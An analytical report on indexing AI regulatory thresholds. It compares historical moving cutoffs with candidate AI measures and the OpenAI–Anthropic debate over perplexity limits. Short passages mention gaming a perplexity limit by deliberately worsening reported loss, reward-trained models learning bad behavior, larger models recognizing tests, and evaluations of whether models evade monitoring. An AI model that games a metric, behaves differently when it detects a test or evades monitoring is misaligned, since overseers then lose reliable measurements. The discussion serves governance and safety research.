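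Developers would defend an AI threshold that rose with the largest training runs, because they would want the increases. A threshold that fell as algorithms improved would be more like the Medicare formula. Each reduction would impose duties on developers who had none before, and they could ask the legislature to postpone it.

Postponement would be especially awkward with a fixed base year, because the first adjustment after a freeze would include all the skipped ones. A merger threshold might jump 15 percent after a three-year freeze. An AI threshold due to halve every year would fall to a sixteenth of its frozen level after a freeze of the same length.

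## What happened when legal cutoffs followed a technical quantity?

Few laws have cutoffs that move with a technical quantity, and the nearest examples were only partly automatic. For years, US officials manually raised a limit on computer exports. Japan bases energy-efficiency targets on the most efficient product on sale. A US rule of January 2025 would have exempted some AI models from export controls as freely available models caught up with them. Each cutoff depended on a quantity that can change much faster than prices or national output, and that engineers can measure in more than one way.

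### Raising a computer limit by hand

The United States requires a license to export powerful computers to certain countries, because the machines have military as well as civilian uses. Until 2006 the rules measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This figure was calculated from the machine's design, using each processor's speed, the length of the numbers it handled and how many processors worked together. An exporter could work out before a sale whether it needed a license, without running the machine, and could not change the answer by picking a convenient test program.

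Computers soon exceeded each limit. In 1998 GAO, the audit office of Congress, was still discussing whether countries such as Russia, China and India could buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. By January 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times as high.

| President's announcement | Limit for countries such as Russia and China | Compared with the previous limit |
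|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 times |

Exports to other countries had their own limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) let exporters ship computers of up to 45,000 MTOPS to a lower-risk group of countries without an individual license.

Congress deliberately slowed these changes through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which required the president to justify a new limit in a report to Congress before it took full effect. Between August 2000 and January 2002, the limit doubled about every six months on average. At that pace, after a six-month wait, a new limit would have been half what officials would then have chosen.

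The reporting duty remained after the rapid increases ended. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls, agreed to raise the computer limit in December 2009. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the president's report did not reach Congress until February 7, 2011. The Bureau of Industry and Security records that the report for an increase agreed at the group's 2015 meeting went to Congress on June 1, 2016.

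The executive branch also never clearly explained how it chose the numbers. It argued that controls were pointless once a computer was "widely available" or its export "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term, so GAO could not assess the limits proposed in July 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) adds that officials had not said which security interests each level of performance was supposed to protect.

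In effect, officials were following an informal index. The limit was supposed to rise with the speed of the machines rival countries could get anyway, but nobody had written down how to measure that. To write a formula, officials would have had to define it, for example as the speed of the fastest machine that at least three foreign companies sold without restrictions.

Without one, the evidence came from whoever had studied the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that a relaxation in 1996 had relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion. The 2002 increase relied on a forecast. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the administration told Congress that powerful machines would flood the market early that year, mainly systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO concluded that the increase was not adequately justified and relied too heavily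 on industry evidence, but it could only criticize, and the limits went up anyway. Like the EPA's biofuel forecast, the administration's forecast came from officials whose policy depended on it, but no court ruled on whether it was neutral.

### A limit that is out of date and a unit that is out of date

When a limit is out of date but the quantity it measures still matters, officials can change the number. For example, they can raise the limit to 85,000 MTOPS if ordinary office computers reach 28,000. No number works well once the unit itself is out of date, meaning that it no longer tracks what the law is concerned with.

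GAO explained in 1998 that MTOPS measured a computer's theoretical speed but not how well it would do a particular job. Two computers with the same rating could perform very differently when simulating an explosion, for example, if one moved data between its processors faster.

Second, buyers could link small computers together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available ones. Suppose the limit is 190,000 MTOPS and a buyer orders ten machines of 50,000 each. None needs a license, but together they have a theoretical capacity of 500,000, though passing data between them would use up some of it. A limit low enough to stop this would cover every machine that could usefully join a cluster, including ordinary business computers.

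In December 2005 the Wassenaar governments agreed to replace MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the new unit, the weighted teraflop, into US rules the following April. The unit counts trillions of floating-point operations per second on numbers at least 64 bits long, multiplied by a weight for the type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. Two machines that each perform 10 trillion operations per second can therefore rate 9 and 3 weighted teraflops.

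This meant that the old limit could not be converted exactly. A single ratio could link the old and new price indexes for tax brackets, but no single ratio converts MTOPS to weighted teraflops, because the ratio differs from machine to machine. Officials had to choose a new limit, which was bound to reclassify some computers that had not changed. The change of unit also revived the earlier dispute over evidence. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report again fell short of what the 1998 defense act required.

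Manufacturers still calculated their own ratings, but with more help. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, the Bureau published a guide to the calculation, which it had prepared with a technical advisory committee. The guide probably settled most questions about arithmetic, but it could not settle whether the unit measured the right thing.

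The second unit, weighted teraflops, then became inadequate too, because it leaves out calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which are most of what AI chips do. The Bureau now measures these chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is one of the cutoffs for the strictest controls. The Bureau introduced its AI chip controls in October 2022 and revised their technical parameters a year later.

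Indexing the MTOPS limit would have solved the delay, because the limit could have risen every January without a report to Congress or a forecast about Itanium. But it would still not have accounted for clusters, and the regular updates might have made that failure harder to notice by making the number look current.

### Letting the best product set the standard

Japan's Top Runner program, which began in 1999, sets energy-efficiency targets for cars, air conditioners, refrigerators and many other products. For each category, a committee convened by the energy ministry finds the most efficient model on the market and bases the target on it, allowing for expected technical progress. The other manufacturers must reach that target some years later. When the target year arrives, the committee can look at the market again and set a new target.

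A manufacturer does not have to bring every model up to the target, because the target applies to the average across all the units it sells. If the target for refrigerators is 350 kilowatt-hours a year, a company that sells 60,000 refrigerators that use 300 kilowatt-hours and 40,000 that use 400 complies, because its average is 340. It can keep selling a cheap, less efficient model if enough customers buy the more efficient one.

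The program is only partly an index. The starting figure comes from the market, but the committee decides which products to compare, how much progress to expect and whether to exclude an unusual model that others could not reasonably copy. Manufacturers supply the test results and join the discussions, where they can settle disputes before the target binds anyone, but can also argue for an easy target. Competition somewhat limits the push for an easy target, since the company with the best product gains if its rivals have to catch up.

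Efficiency rose substantially in many categories, and refrigerators improved by much more than the government had expected. How much of this the program caused is unclear, because manufacturers were improving their products anyway. The refrigerator figures also came from an official test that did not reflect home use, where refrigerators consumed far more electricity than their labels stated. When Japan changed the test in 2006, the labeled consumption of similar models rose sharply. As with MTOPS, the old target was precise, but the quantity it measured was no longer quite the right one.

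A similar rule for AI would set the cutoff relative to the largest training run, for instance at one tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared such a rule with fixed thresholds. They forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would have passed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and between 45 and 148 would have passed 10²⁶. More models would pass these thresholds each year than the year before. A cutoff at one tenth of the largest run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35.

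A steady count would help a regulator plan its staffing. But a larger leading run would loosen the rule for everyone else, whereas in Top Runner a better leading product makes the standard stricter. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, the cutoff would rise to the size of the previous record, and new models smaller than that would be exempt without being any safer.

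One company's decision could matter this much because the size of the largest run changes erratically. Kumar and Manning calculate that the largest model of 2020 accounted for 46 percent of the compute used for all the models in their data that year, and the largest of 2022 for 15 percent. Their figures come from the research group Epoch AI's database, which covers only notable models and lags behind releases by some months, whereas Japan's committee can ask manufacturers for test results under an official standard.

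### A cutoff tied to the best open model

The closest any AI rule has come to an automatic cutoff is a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A closed model is one whose developer has not published its weights. The Bureau would normally refuse a license for anywhere other than the United States and 18 trusted destinations.

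The rule did not control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and this was a reason to let the cutoff move. A hostile government that can download a strong open model gains nothing by stealing a weaker closed one, so controls on the weaker model only burden its developer.

The exemption worked in three steps. The first was to identify the most advanced published model, judged "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The second was to estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were then exempt. The effective rule was this:

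**cutoff = 10²⁶ operations, or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever is larger**

At first the exemption probably made no difference, because the Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But if a developer anywhere, including China, had published an open model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the cutoff would have tripled without a new rule. The owner of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could then have exported it without a license.

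Better methods reduce the compute needed to match a given model, which would have brought the cutoff back down. To give exporters certainty, the note also stated that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". The effective-compute proposal would instead lower the cutoff as algorithms improve.

The cutoff was certain, but it didn't adjust for more efficient training methods. If new published methods had halved the compute needed to match the open model, from 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, the cutoff would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁶. A developer using those methods could then have trained a closed model well ahead of the open one and still avoided the controls.

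Secret methods would have caused the same problem from the start. The Bureau explained that closed developers had private techniques that let them get more from the same compute, but the exemption counted compute as if everyone used published techniques. A developer with better private techniques could have stayed below the cutoff with a stronger model than any freely available one. The Bureau's explanation described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the legal text compared numbers of operations.

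### Careful counting, loose comparison

The rule defined its unit with unusual care. It took a simple network with N learned values and counted 2N operations to process one piece of data and 4N to adjust the values afterward. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes this many:

**total operations = 6 × N × D**

Training a model with 1 trillion learned values on 20 trillion pieces of text would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which was over the limit. Later fine-tuning also counted. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to include the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to include the operations used to train it, but no operation was counted twice.

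The comparison with open models was far less precise. The note did not specify which benchmarks to use or how to combine them, so if one open model was best at mathematics and another at programming, the choice of tests could have decided which one set the cutoff. The second step, finding the fewest operations needed to train such a model, was even harder. Nobody would train a huge model just to find that number, so it would always have been an estimate.

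An exporter could decide for itself whether its model was exempt, relying on the Bureau's guidance or on any technical opinions published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise it could ask the Bureau for a ruling. The Bureau would therefore have written the rule, interpreted the measurement and enforced the result. A company that disagreed would have had few other options, because the export control statute exempts such decisions from public comment and from most ordinary court review.

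The note also named the AI Safety Institute without mentioning a successor, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its mission. A name is easy to replace, but the episode shows that a new technical body can change faster than the statistical agencies that produce GNP and the CPI.

For chips, the Bureau preferred a fixed schedule. Approved data center companies from outside the trusted destinations could install up to a set amount of computing power in each country, measured in total processing performance. The allowance rose in steps from 633 million at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, eight times the starting amount. The Bureau had forecast how large the leading clusters would become and set the allowance about 12 months behind them. Companies could plan around these numbers, but the Bureau gave none beyond 2027 and promised annual reviews instead.

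Neither the schedule nor the moving cutoff got a real test. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department objected to the policy as a whole, calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", so the withdrawal is not evidence that the moving cutoff was unworkable. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the department did not specifically address the controls on model weights.

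The formal repeal stalled. A final rule that would have rescinded parts of the framework went to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and the Bureau withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement not to enforce it was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also found no formal repeal. The moving cutoff was therefore still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, a year after the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

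## Which AI measurements could serve as an index, and how far do they disagree?

An AI threshold could be indexed to the efficiency of training methods, the size of the largest training runs, the dollar cost of training, a combined score on tests of ability, or a model's skill at predicting text. Researchers and AI companies publish these measurements, but no government statistical agency does, and the published figures differ far more than rival price indexes do.

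### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the natural index for a threshold meant to fall as methods improve, as in the effective-compute proposal. The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, where Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted equations relating language models' prediction errors to compute, data and date. They found that better methods took about eight months to cut the error as much as doubling compute would, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The rate also varied with the form of the equation, so the researchers had to choose a preferred form.

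*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on whether a single rate exists. It finds that the measured gain from better methods depends strongly on the size of the training run and on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a training run of 10²² FLOP but cuts it to a tenth for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would presumably use the tenfold saving, but that would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, where the saving is smaller.

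According to the same paper, two such changes could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, though this conclusion relies partly on extrapolation. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave smaller models more training data for the same compute. Compute budgets for notable models were growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so some of what looked like steady invention may have come from developers training at larger scales, where these changes help more. If training runs stopped growing, the gains might slow, but a law based on a halving every eight months would keep lowering the threshold.

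*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test results instead of prediction error. It looks for models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute or exceed it with the same compute. But it had too few starting models of different sizes to check whether the rate of improvement depends on scale.

Evidence from 2026 suggests large gains in training efficiency but doesn't give a rate. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Many took far less. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Since June, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold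 of 10²⁵ FLOP.

If Kaplan is right, the thresholds in California and New York could miss some of the most capable models. But outsiders can't turn these remarks into an index without each model's compute total. OpenAI published a chart of its models' progress in November 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs.

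### What the disagreement would do to a threshold

Suppose a law set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and halved it whenever better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The threshold would soon depend more on the choice of halving time than on the starting number.

| Halving time | Threshold after one year | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
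| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

After three years, the highest threshold is about 25 times the lowest. By comparison, the Boskin Commission estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. That estimate is disputed, but an error of that size would change a price-indexed threshold by only about 3 percent over three years.

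A fixed base year would not solve this, because it removes an error once a better estimate arrives, and researchers disagree about which estimate is better. The gap between the thresholds these estimates imply also widens every year. If the law assumed 14 months and the truth was 5, then after three years a developer could use 25 times the intended compute without any duties. If the law made the opposite mistake, it would impose duties on models that used a twenty-fifth of the intended compute.

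Developers could also slow the threshold's fall by keeping their best methods secret, a weakness it would share with the AI Diffusion Rule's cutoff.

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's database of notable models is the main public source on training compute and has estimates for more than 450 models. A model counts as notable if, for example, researchers have cited it over 1,000 times or it cost more than $1 million to train. McCandlish said people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, so an index that relied on outside estimates could be too high.

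The forecasts by Kumar and Manning show how many choices such data require. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned part of it to training models for release, and divided that part among models of different sizes in line with past patterns. They had two figures for the growth of the total. Training compute in the database had grown by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023, while another forecast had compute for all AI work growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which produced an annual growth factor of 4.1, and acknowledged that the weighting was subjective. Over three years, the lower rate multiplies compute by 39 and the higher one by 250.

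Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶, compared with about 30 and 2 in April 2025. The forecast of 81 may be too high, because they assumed that developers would keep dividing compute among models much as before, and the Claude models that stayed below 10²⁶ suggest that this assumption may not hold.

Kumar and Manning's steadier forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year for a cutoff at one tenth of the largest run, depends on the same assumption. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for about 90 percent of the training compute in the data. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 37 percent, but they allowed this share to range from 5 to 50 percent. With the same total compute, the cutoff would be ten times as high at a 50 percent share as at a 5 percent share.

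These counts also differ from the number of models a regulator would supervise. Some developers release models only in other countries, which would lower that number. But it could also rise, because companies that modify somebody else's model may acquire duties of their own.

A deeper problem is deciding which compute to count. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the main phase of training took 90 to 99 percent of the total compute. Developers now use large amounts outside that phase. They train separate models to grade answers, and they use existing models to write training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the main phase. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities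 with 3 percent of its training compute. If a law counted only the small model's own training, a company could use a lot of compute to train the large model, keep it private, and release the small one below the threshold.

Some operations also add far more capability than others. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science, while GPT-4o scored 48 percent. Epoch AI believes that o1 was built on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. The article argues that updating the threshold could account for better methods if they affected only the main phase of training, but probably not for a training process whose parts keep changing. This is a serious objection to indexing any compute threshold, because the index would adjust the number of operations while the capability each operation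 adds also changed.

### Training cost in dollars

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would mainly have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The cost would have been based on average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The bill would have adjusted the $100 million each year for inflation, using California's consumer price index.

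That index covers what households buy, but the price of computing usually falls while other prices rise. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so the bill would apply. At $1 an hour, the training would cost $69 million, and the bill would not apply to the same model.

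Inflation adjustment would have widened the gap. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that chips will become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If rents per chip stayed the same and consumer prices rose 3 percent a year, the dollar limit would reach about $109 million after three years and buy almost five times as much compute as the original $100 million. To keep the limit tied to a constant amount of compute, a law would have to lower it using an index of computing prices.

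Spending is easier to check than estimates of algorithmic progress, because accountants can verify what a company paid a supplier. But SB 1047 used the market price of computing power, and a company that owns its chips pays no rent. The company would have to estimate the market price, and it could choose among prices for long contracts, short contracts and different suppliers.

### Composite capability scores

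A law could also measure what models do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. In a common version of the method, a model with capability C taking a test of difficulty D gets this:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))**

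The parameter s measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the answers right. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty gets 73 percent right, and one 20 points above gets 88 percent. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so new results can change the scores of old models. A law would therefore have to specify which vintage of the scores it uses.

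The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. It finds that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. A separate measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and it shows a 40 percent acceleration starting in October 2024. A law tied to Epoch's score would have moved earlier and further than one tied to METR's measure.

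The scale also has no natural zero, so ratios between scores mean nothing. A rise from 130 to 156 is 20 percent. If 50 were subtracted from every score, the ranking and the gaps between models would stay the same, but that rise would become 80 to 106, or 32.5 percent. The formula for merger thresholds multiplies a base amount by a ratio, so it can't use these scores. A law could still set a cutoff at a particular score, or use the scores with data on training compute to estimate algorithmic efficiency, as Epoch AI does.

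According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the setup available to the public. Such choices can change a score even if the model stays the same.

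### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity, the fifth candidate, measures how well a model predicts text after the main phase of training. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the calculation is:

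**(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) ÷ 3 = 0.767**

This average is the log-perplexity, which developers also call loss. A lower number is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity across the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes OpenAI's own results, although they would show competitors where the company stood. Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

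The published figures show how hard it would be to plan around such a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's log-perplexity scores for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own computer code. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model of November scored 0.732. From that score, reaching the range would take two and a half to four months at the new rate, and one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate.

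Nobody has established why the decline accelerated. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its main training runs, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline may not last. OpenAI's capability scores accelerated much less, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the acceleration comes partly from how OpenAI measured the decline. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

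Scores from different companies also use different units. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. The one that splits it into 10 tokens averages 1.2 per token, and the one that splits it into 15 averages 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct this, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not hard. The companies would still need to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

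### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and training rewards good results. OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's capability scores, both reported by 机器之心, show how much that stage can add.

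| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, compiled the scores in the last column, and outsiders cannot fully check them. But OpenAI's own chart supports the same point. Mowshowitz observes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. An index based on perplexity would barely have moved while reasoning models arrived.

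Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For instance, they could change how training slows down near the end or add other training goals, without much effect on the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Making a capability score look worse, by contrast, would mean selling a weaker product or misreporting the results. Los Angeles had a similar reason not to distort its firefighters' pay, since it had to pay the rate itself. This is a strong argument for measuring finished models, though a developer could still test a model in a weak setup or choose which results to submit.

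Commenters on Davidmanheim's post disagreed about how much gaming to expect. Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting useful capabilities. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game.

The third objection is that a limit on loss would change how companies train. They could build smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach bad behavior. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize a test. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade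 monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Together these would give a fuller picture than one number, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each measure.

### Evidence that only the company can see

METR tried to measure that speed-up directly by having staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

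The cause is disputed too. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, around the time reasoning models were introduced, and suggests that Anthropic's models had the same one a year later.

Readers cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed it because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable and would apply to almost any detailed measure of how a leading company improves its models. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement, but it would have let other researchers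 try to resolve it.

In the public version of an earlier report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe low but thought the company's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a law had set a limit at 2, Anthropic's duties could have depended on a difference of 0.03 that outsiders could not check.

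No law requires advance notice of a change to the method behind any of the five measures. The table compares the measures on the other conditions that make an index trustworthy.

| Measure | Can outsiders repeat it? | Could those who supply the data gain from the result? | Independent inputs | Other users who might notice errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Partly; the newest methods and compute totals are private | Yes, developers could | Few models at each size | Researchers and forecasters |
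| Largest training runs | Partly; the database relies on estimates | Yes | One run sets the figure | Researchers and forecasters |
| Training cost | No | Yes | One developer's estimate for each model | Auditors and investors, for total spending |
| Composite capability score | Yes for Epoch AI's index, no for Anthropic's | Yes, though a low score may cost sales | Many benchmarks | Researchers and customers |
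| Perplexity | No; each company uses its own data | Yes | One data set for each company | Mainly the companies' own researchers |

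## How could an indexed AI threshold be written?

Several people have proposed AI thresholds that adjust automatically, but they disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under an early proposal, posted on an internet forum in response to Executive Order 14110, regulators would estimate what ordinary methods could achieve with 10²⁶ operations. A developer with better methods would have to report any model that reached the same level, even if training it took less compute. According to the post, experts might struggle to agree on the baseline and would have to keep revising it. One commenter objected that complex rules are harder to enforce, and that a threshold used only for reporting should cover the most powerful models of the day.

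Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also expects the threshold to rise, so that it affects only a few leading systems. This assumes dangerous models will keep needing huge training runs, which perhaps only five to ten companies can afford. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case, and the Claude models trained below 10²⁶ FLOP suggest this has begun.

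*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold. Better algorithms let developers train more dangerous models with the same compute, which favors a lower threshold. But they also let startups and universities train capable models, and a lower threshold would burden these smaller developers. Regulators may also learn that models above the threshold are harmless, or society may get better at coping with them, which would favor a higher one. Heim and Koessler conclude that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. They would let regulators override even a threshold that adjusts automatically.

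Other proposals define the threshold relative to the leading models. Kumar and Manning set the cutoff at a tenth of the largest training run and suggest that a regulator could reset it every three months. They forecast that the number of models caught each year would stay steady, but the same rule would have caught 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead covers systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. It warns that very few systems would qualify if capability scores grew more slowly.

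*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a compute threshold above which nobody could train a model. An expert panel would revise it whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. The proposal includes a large safety margin because capability tests are imprecise.

### Three designs in one California bill

SB 1047 came closest to putting such a rule into law. Until June 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. This was a threshold in effective compute with 2024 as the base year, but no one published an index, and each developer had to make the comparison itself.

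According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics worried that the performance test would cover smaller models over time. The test was designed to do this, but the sponsor removed it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) added a $100 million cost test in its place. The clause adjusting that amount for inflation specified an index, a publisher, a yearly period, a start date and a rounding rule.

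The article *SB 1047 Is Weakened* objected that a law designed to grow stricter would now weaken as computing became cheaper. Commenters disagreed about how much this mattered. One called the bill only mildly weakened, because it still covered the largest developers, but accepted that models costing less than $100 million might eventually be dangerous. Another expected the first dangerous models to be expensive, which would give the government time to respond before cheap ones arrived.

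The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed letting a new state body update the definition starting in 2027. Inside Global Tech reports that the final bill let a state agency adjust the compute threshold. Before the governor vetoed it, the bill had relied first on a technical comparison, then on a price index, and finally on officials' judgment.

### A specimen clause

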